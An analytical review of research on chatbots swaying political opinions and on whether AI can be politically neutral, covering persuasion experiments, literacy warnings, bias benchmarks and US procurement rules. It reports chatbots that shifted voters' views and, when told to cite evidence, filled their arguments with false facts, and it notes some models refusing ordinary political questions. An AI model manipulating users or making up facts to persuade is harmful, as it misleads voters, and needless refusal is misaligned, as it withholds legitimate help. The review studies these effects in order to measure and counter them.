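For the *Nature* paper *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk before the 2024 election for about six minutes with a chatbot supporting either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Harris voters moved almost 4 points out of 100 towards Trump, and Trump voters about 2.3 points towards Harris. Smithsonian Magazine instead reports that it was Trump supporters who moved almost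 4 points. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the shift was about 10 points.

A month later, the American shifts were weaker but still detectable. They seldom changed how anyone planned to vote, but Myers and Rosenbluth report in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* that a brief conversation was roughly four times as persuasive as a traditional television ad.

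In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on more than 700 issues with almost 77,000 people in the UK. The chatbots moved opinions by about 8.3 points when simply told to be persuasive, and by almost 11 when told to fill their arguments with facts and evidence. The extra facts were often wrong. With this instruction, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from roughly 80% to 60%. Fisher's chatbots were told to answer briefly, so they couldn't make much use of this method.

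### Noticing bias and knowing about AI

About 54% of people who talked to a biased chatbot said afterwards that it was likely or definitely biased. Fisher and colleagues found that noticing the bias had no significant effect on how much it influenced people, and they found some evidence that people who knew more about AI were influenced less. Their analysis is not enough to support either conclusion.

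To test AI knowledge, they added a single term to the model for opinions:

$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 L + \beta_2 C + \beta_3 K + \epsilon$$

$K$ is 1 for people who said they knew more about AI than most, and 0 for everyone else. $\beta_3$ therefore measures whether knowledgeable people moved further left or right overall, whichever chatbot they had. It can't show whether they resisted the bias. Resistance would mean moving less to the left with the liberal chatbot and less to the right with the conservative one, and in a single term these two effects would tend to cancel out. Testing for it requires interaction terms, which let each chatbot's effect depend on knowledge:

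$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 L + \beta_2 C + \beta_3 K + \beta_4 LK + \beta_5 CK + \epsilon$$

If knowledge protects people, $\beta_4$ should be positive and $\beta_5$ negative. The appendix reports no such terms for either task.

The main evidence that knowing about AI protects people from a chatbot's bias is a coefficient of −0.79 (p = 0.01) for Democrats on conservative topics. Democrats who knew more about AI moved further left on these topics, including those who used the liberal or neutral chatbot. The more knowledgeable Democrats were also about six years younger on average, which might be part of the reason. Knowledge made no significant difference in the other three opinion analyses. In the budget task, two of eight tests reached the looser 0.10 level, and chance alone would produce about one.

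The analysis of noticing bias has the same flaw. Participants also answered the question about bias after the conversations, so being persuaded may have made a chatbot seem fairer. The study can't establish whether people who noticed the bias were "just as influenced" as those who didn't, although Petrova (2025) wrote in *Just a few chats with a biased AI can alter your political opinions* that they were. Fisher and colleagues describe the knowledge result as a hypothesis for further research and warn that the sample may have been too small to detect an effect of noticing.

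### Education and bridging the divide

Fisher nevertheless sees AI education as a promising defence. Technical fixes depend on whoever controls the model, and anyone can bias a chatbot with a short instruction. Fisher told GeekWire that with education, "you're protecting yourself" however biased the model is. Fisher also suggested to Science News that people may trust chatbots' facts because they see machines as less fallible than humans. If so, learning that chatbots make mistakes could help.

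Fisher told GeekWire that the same influence "may be an interesting tool to bridge political divide", since it moved people towards the other party's positions. The experiments offer limited support for this because they didn't measure how participants felt about the other party, and Democrats and Republicans can move towards each other's positions without understanding each other better. The Nature study is slightly more encouraging. Lisa Argyle, a social scientist at Purdue University, told Science News that the chatbots made people feel warmer towards the opposing candidate without changing their view of their own candidate.

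### Trials of education, warnings and labels

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) later avoided the main problem with Fisher's analysis by randomly assigning the protection itself. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, they tested LLMimic, a tutorial in which people play the part of a language model in training. They predict words, imitate sample answers and choose the replies that a reward system prefers. The 274 participants either completed the tutorial or watched a video on the history of AI. They then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money out of them for no stated cause, or promoted certain hotels.

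The tutorial reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42% (p = 0.045). For example, if half of an untrained group were persuaded, about 37% of a trained group would be. The result only just reached significance, and none of the tasks was political. The tutorial also included examples of manipulation, so the benefit may not come from understanding how models work. Participants' ratings of their own AI expertise, which resemble Fisher's measure, didn't significantly predict resistance.

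There is better evidence for a short warning. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans, using GPT-4.1 for housing policy and Grok 4.5 for 15 other political questions. Before the conversation, some participants read that language models can be instructed to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. The chatbot then argued against each participant's position, or in a random direction if the participant was near the middle.

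The warning cut attitude change by about 48%, with a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 60%. The reduction averaged about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and how far people moved without a warning varied widely by topic. Adding to the warning which side the chatbot would argue for made no significant difference. The warnings did not significantly reduce general trust in AI.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested warnings about partisan bias on 2,144 Americans. GPT-4.1 tried to talk each participant out of an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Telling people beforehand that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party reduced the change in belief by 23%. Adding details about the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,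 raised this to 28%. Both warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than a general statement that AI systems may be biased.

Labels that only identify AI as the author seem to protect people much less. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 people a message supporting a policy and attributed it to an expert AI model, a human policy expert or nobody. The messages moved support by 9.74 points on average, and the AI label made almost no difference compared with no label (0.11 points, with a confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96). Calling the AI an "expert" may have made it more credible. The interval is also consistent with a small protective effect, so the difference in raw points between the effects of the label and of Orchinik and Rand's warning may not be large.

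In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues studied 2,582 people writing about social issues, some with an AI assistant that suggested slanted ways to continue their sentences. The assistant shifted its users' attitudes, partly because they wrote the slanted views themselves. People may find it harder to argue against a sentence they have just written than against a chatbot's reply. Fan and colleagues cite the study as evidence that such influence can persist even when people know the text may be biased.

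### Why a warning can work when noticing does not

Fisher's null result on noticing bias is consistent with the success of warnings, because the analysis couldn't detect resistance. There are also reasons to expect a warning to work better than noticing the bias unaided. A warning reaches everyone, including the roughly 46% who didn't notice the bias in Fisher's experiments. It also comes before the arguments, whereas someone who notices the bias halfway through a conversation may already have accepted several points.

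The content of a warning matters too. Orchinik and Rand draw on the theory that people resist when they recognise an attempt to persuade them. A person can notice that a chatbot favours veterans' services and still take its advice as sincere, and a label naming AI as the author gives no information about the AI's aims. DiGiuseppe and Robison found signs of active resistance in their transcripts, where people who received the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more.

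This resistance can also keep people from accepting accurate information. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, the chatbot was instructed to be truthful and defended the expert consensus. Of the people who had strongly held the mistaken belief, 34.4% abandoned it when given no warning and 22.1% did so after the stronger warning. The researchers told Republicans that the model leaned left and told Democrats that the same model leaned right, and both groups became more likely to see it as biased against them.

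## The argument that AI cannot be politically neutral but can come closer

Warnings and education help people resist a biased chatbot, but developers can also try to make the chatbot less biased. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that developers can reduce political bias but never remove it. They define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and propose eight "approximations", practical techniques that bring a system closer to neutrality.

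### Why full neutrality may be impossible

The theoretical argument is that any answer on a political topic takes a position. A moderate answer does too, because the centre is also a political position. Staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality depends on values such as tolerance and civility. No one could confirm that a system was neutral either, because its effects are uncertain and nobody can fully know its makers' intentions.

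These points concern different kinds of neutrality. Neutrality of effect means not helping one side more than another, and neutrality of intent means not trying to help one side more. Neutrality of justification means not basing political principles on the belief that one way of life is better than others. A football referee who applies the same rules to both teams can be neutral in intent, but the stronger team will still usually win. A chatbot that refuses to discuss police funding may help whoever wants to keep the current budget, even if its developer didn't intend to. The point about inaction therefore counts only against neutrality of effect.

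The point about the centre shows that a moderate answer isn't neutral, but a chatbot can describe the main positions without recommending the middle one. It must still use some judgment to select and order them. The point about confirming neutrality is weaker, because a system could be neutral even if no one could prove it. Developers' training guidelines and hidden instructions also partly reveal their intentions.

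Fisher and colleagues grant that neutrality of justification may be possible for people who accept that it rests on values such as tolerance. The paper's title therefore claims more than its argument establishes. The argument works well against neutrality of effect and against the idea that neutrality can be free of all values.

The practical argument is that both the text models learn from and the people who rate their answers during RLHF have political leanings. Individual answers also vary at random. A model that argued for more police spending in half its replies and against it in the other half would be neutral on average, but each reply would be one-sided. These are good reasons to expect some bias in current models, but they don't show that bias is unavoidable.

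Fisher and colleagues argue that partial neutrality is worth pursuing, drawing on the philosopher Joseph Raz's statement that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". But if the political spectrum has no neutral point, it is unclear what a partly neutral AI is closer to. Partial neutrality makes more sense when applied to one kind of bias at a time. A chatbot that writes equally good essays for and against police funding is more even-handed than one that argues well only for cuts, whether or not a perfectly neutral chatbot could exist.

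### Whether neutrality is desirable

Fisher and colleagues argue that neutrality lets people make up their own minds and respects the fact that reasonable people disagree. They add that it is hard to know which political view is best. They also give reasons against neutrality. People may prefer a chatbot that shares their opinions, or see attempts at neutrality as censorship. Presenting every view could overwhelm them, and treating both sides equally could mean repeating misinformation if one side's sources are less reliable.

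The evidence is mixed on whether people prefer neutral models. Fisher and colleagues cite several studies in which people favoured models that reinforced their own views. But *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports that a Stanford and Dartmouth study of 10,000 Americans found that people preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their party.

Fisher and colleagues also note that US companies have free speech rights. Those rights are a reason not to force companies to be neutral, but they don't make neutrality a bad goal for companies that choose it.

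### The eight approximations

Four of the techniques apply to a single reply. Suppose a user asks whether the city should spend more on police.

- With refusal, the chatbot declines to answer. The reply can't argue for either side, but the user learns nothing. Refusing only one side's questions would also make the system biased overall.
- With avoidance, it gives related information without answering, such as the number of officers the city employs. This can frustrate the user, and a plain fact may look like advice. If the chatbot mentions that police receive 30% of the budget, for example, the user may take 30% to be the right amount.
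- With reasonable pluralism, it presents all the reasonable views, such as hiring more officers, keeping the budget as it is, or moving money to mental health teams. This is close to the roadmap's Overton pluralism and has the same drawbacks: somebody must decide what is reasonable, and weak claims may get the same standing as strong ones. The answers also tend to be long.
- With output transparency, it can take a side if it discloses the bias, perhaps by beginning "From a progressive point of view". The argument may still sway the user.

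Another three describe how a system behaves across many conversations.

- Uniform neutrality means giving similar answers whoever asks, so people in liberal and conservative districts get the same reply about police. It also means treating comparable topics alike, for instance by expressing similar sentiment about Trump and Obama. The cost is less personal advice. A chatbot that told everyone to cut police spending would also be giving uniform answers.
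- Reflective neutrality means matching each user's own bias. Someone who wants more police hears arguments for more, and someone who wants fewer hears arguments for fewer. Users get what they want but may seldom meet an opposing view.
- System transparency means that the developer publishes the system's known leanings and explains their sources where possible. A user could then choose a chatbot knowing that it tends to favour police cuts, but the bias remains.

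The last technique, neutrality through diversity, applies to all AI systems together. If some chatbots argue for more police spending and others against it, people can compare them or choose one they like. But contradictory answers may confuse people, and some systems may spread misinformation.

The paper's formula for diversity requires only that the variance of the systems' answers exceed some threshold. If eight of ten chatbots oppose more police spending (scored −1) and two support it (scored +1), the variance is 0.64, so this lopsided market would pass a threshold of 0.5. The formula also ignores how many people use each chatbot.

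Uniform and reflective neutrality conflict. If $M(x \mid K)$ is the system's answer to question $x$ given facts $K$ about the user, uniform neutrality requires

$$M(x \mid K) \approx M(x \mid L)$$

for any two users with facts $K$ and $L$. Reflective neutrality instead gives a user with bias $j$ a model $M_j$ that has the same bias. When $K$ describes a supporter of police spending and $L$ an opponent, the first rule requires similar answers and the second requires opposing ones. A company can offer uniform answers by default and reflective ones on request, but one answer can't do both. Schaul reports that in 2023 Sam Altman proposed roughly this arrangement for ChatGPT, with a default "as neutral as possible" and personalisation for people who want something else.

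Fisher and colleagues rate each technique on utility, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency, meaning the user's control over what information they get. In their ratings, no technique satisfies both safety and agency, with five satisfying only agency and three only safety. They also use fairness, the impartial treatment of all viewpoints, to judge how close a technique is to true neutrality, but output transparency, system transparency and reflective neutrality all fail on it. The two kinds of transparency are better described as ways to be honest about bias than to approach neutrality.

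### Choosing a technique for each question

The paper gives an example decision tree for choosing among the four techniques for single replies. The tree first separates requests for information from requests for opinions. An opinion question about police spending has several commonly debated answers, and a balanced overview is feasible, so the tree leads to reasonable pluralism. If the user asks for a Republican's answer, it leads to output transparency. A simple factual question, such as where to vote, gets a direct answer. Fisher and colleagues also suggest letting users vote on the responses they prefer, an approach that is more flexible but may favour the majority.

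For disputed facts, the tree separates good-faith questions, which show real curiosity, from bad-faith ones, which assume a conspiracy or are meant to manipulate the chatbot. According to Monitaur's *Exploring political bias and persuasion in LLMs with Dr. Jillian Fisher*, Fisher illustrated this distinction on a 2026 podcast with Area 51, the secretive US military base that features in many UFO theories. Under the paper's scheme, a chatbot would treat a question about the main arguments for and against a conspiracy theory as good faith and give a balanced overview. It would refuse to answer a bad-faith question, such as how much longer "they" can keep it a secret.

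It is hard for a chatbot to judge someone's motives from their words alone. A curious person who has heard about Area 51 only from conspiracy videos may repeat the videos' wording, while someone who wants propaganda can ask politely for "both sides". Refusing to answer the curious person could also seem to confirm that there is a secret.

### The political nutrition label

To put system transparency into practice, Fisher and colleagues propose a political nutrition label, modelled on food labels. It would show where a system falls on several political scales, such as economic issues, social issues and attitudes to the establishment. It would also describe possible sources of bias, including the training data and the make-up of the teams that built and tested the system. Each country and language would have its own label, because the same answer can seem moderate in one country and radical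 in another.

Choosing the scales is itself a political decision. A government could require labels, but a ruling party might then demand a measure of how much each model supports its leader. Independent organisations would have less reason to do this, but they have little money and can't force companies to cooperate. A label also leaves the bias in place. Fisher's earlier experiments didn't show that noticing a bias protects people from it, so a label may work better if it also warns users that the chatbot could persuade them.

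### The test of early-2025 models

Fisher and colleagues tested which techniques ten models already used in single replies. Their prompts covered voting, universal human rights, political opinions and conspiracy theories, and included some harmful requests. For each type of question they chose a desired response, mostly by following the decision tree. GPT-4o labelled the models' answers. Two people checked 15 answers for each of seven tasks and agreed with its labels 75% of the time on average.

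The table shows how often four of the models gave the desired response, and how often people agreed with the labels, all in percent.

| Questions (desired response) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek R1 | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting (direct answer) | 88.6 | 93.2 | 90.9 | 90.9 | 93 |
| Universal rights (direct answer) | 64.6 | 8.3 | 64.6 | 20.8 | 50 |
| Harmful requests (refusal) | 100 | 93.3 | 70.0 | 16.7 | 90 |
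| Political opinions (reasonable pluralism) | 99.3 | 98.0 | 91.9 | 69.1 | 84 |

Fisher and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o came closest to the desired responses overall. Its lead over Claude comes mainly from universal rights and from good-faith questions about conspiracies, where GPT-4o gave the desired balanced overview 82.4% of the time and Claude did so 29.4% of the time. Humans agreed with the labels only 50% of the time on rights and 74% of the time on those conspiracy questions. GPT-4o also labelled its own answers, which may have helped it.

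The desired responses are also debatable. The rights questions came from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and a model that presented several views on them did not give the desired response. But the declaration includes a right to paid holidays, which Americans debate as a matter of policy. For bad-faith conspiracy questions, the researchers made avoidance the desired response even though the tree led to refusal, partly so that every technique would appear in at least one task.

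Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief by Fisher and six co-authors, concludes from this test that open-source models show more political bias overall and engage more readily with harmful content. On political opinions, R1 took a side without disclosing it in 20.8% of cases and Llama in 8.1%, compared with 0.7% for GPT-4o and none for Claude. But the open model OLMo 2 took sides less often than the closed GPT-4o Mini (2.0% against 6.0%). On universal rights, the closed Gemini 1.5 Flash gave biased answers 18.8% of the time, while the open OLMo 2 and Qwen 2.5 gave none. R1 also engaged with harmful requests less than its results suggest, because two-thirds of its answers avoided the request without formally refusing.

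All the models tested are now several generations old, so the test is mainly useful as a demonstration of the method. The brief recommends that policymakers encourage transparency and more research on which approximations of neutrality are feasible and which ones users value.

### US government policy

The White House's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the order's transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. In Fisher's terms, the order combines neutrality of intent with system transparency.

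The order also illustrates the argument that definitions of neutrality take sides. It describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a "destructive" ideology and includes the concepts of systemic racism and unconscious bias in it. Many Americans think those concepts describe real things, so a model that excluded them would seem biased to many users.

The guidance for carrying out the order left out the reference to diversity. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to request basic documents from vendors, such as model cards, which summarise a model's training, risks and test scores. Agencies that need more assurance can ask for system prompts and bias test results. These disclosures resemble the nutrition label, but they go to government buyers and have no common format. Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting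 vendors evaluate themselves.

In autumn 2026 the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, issued a softer contract clause. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the clause drops the ban on partisan judgments and calls for "reasonable efforts" to make models answer factually. But it lets the government run its own tests for bias, unsolicited ideological content and "other factors determined by the Government", and suspend a model at any time. That open-ended list leaves room for the kind of political abuse that Fisher and colleagues feared from government labels.

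The Pentagon kept the original language. In an October memo, it told its buyers that the White House's neutrality rules are mandatory and supplied contract templates they can adapt (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

### Companies' own measures

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic worded from five political angles. GPT-5 grades the answers from 0 to 1 for faults such as giving personal opinions, covering one side more fully or amplifying the user's anger. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored up to 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Even OpenAI's reference answers didn't score zero, which fits the view that neutrality comes in degrees, although a strict grader could also explain it.

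OpenAI estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show political bias. The estimate covers replies on every subject, including cooking and code, so it doesn't measure how often answers to political questions are biased.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing sides, such as one for an essay defending Democratic healthcare policy and another defending the Republican alternative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether each model helped both sides equally well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The test measures uniform neutrality between topics but is a weaker measure of pluralism, since a model can score well by writing two equally one-sided essays. Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing views in only 35% of its answers.

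Both companies count unjustified refusals as a fault, whereas Fisher and colleagues count refusal as a way to approximate neutrality. How often a model refuses also depends on the questions. Sonnet 4.5 refused only 3% of the requests in Anthropic's test, but Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* found that the model repeatedly declined to answer two political quizzes.

### Independent tests in 2026

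In June 2026, Schaul put more than two dozen political questions to six models for the Washington Post and recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments was 80% for GPT-5.5, 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Arya (a model marketed as conservative), 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini presented both sides in the other 93%.

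The models had to answer in at most 30 words, which left little room for several viewpoints. Gemini could fit them in, but the limit may have made other models look more one-sided than they are in ordinary use. OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce the results, and Google said the same of Gemini's one-sided answers. Presenting both sides also has the drawback that Fisher and colleagues describe. When Schaul asked whether the US should conquer new territory for its resources, only Gemini offered an argument in favour.

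Tests can give conflicting results even about the direction of a model's bias. In the Post's test, Grok gave only left-leaning arguments more often than only right-leaning ones. But The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that when the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about the news to four chatbots, Grok's biased answers mostly favoured the right. The questions differed, and the versions of Grok may have too. A nutrition label for Grok would therefore depend heavily on the test used.

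These tests also don't measure the effect of personalisation, which matters for the conflict between uniform and reflective neutrality. Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) studied this effect with 160 ChatGPT users in five states just before the November 2026 midterm elections. Each participant's account received the same political questions four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Repeating each setting let the researchers separate the effect of memory from random variation. Two language models then rated each answer from −3 (favouring Democrats) to +3 (favouring Republicans).

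CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that memory moved answers towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations on average (p < 0.05). Personalised and impersonal answers also differed by about 0.1 points more on the seven-point scale than two impersonal answers did. ChatGPT told people how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised.

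The figures are preliminary. The average effect is small, so ChatGPT was still much closer to uniform neutrality than to reflective neutrality. But the participants hadn't asked for answers that suited their party, and someone who sees only their own version can't easily notice a difference in emphasis.
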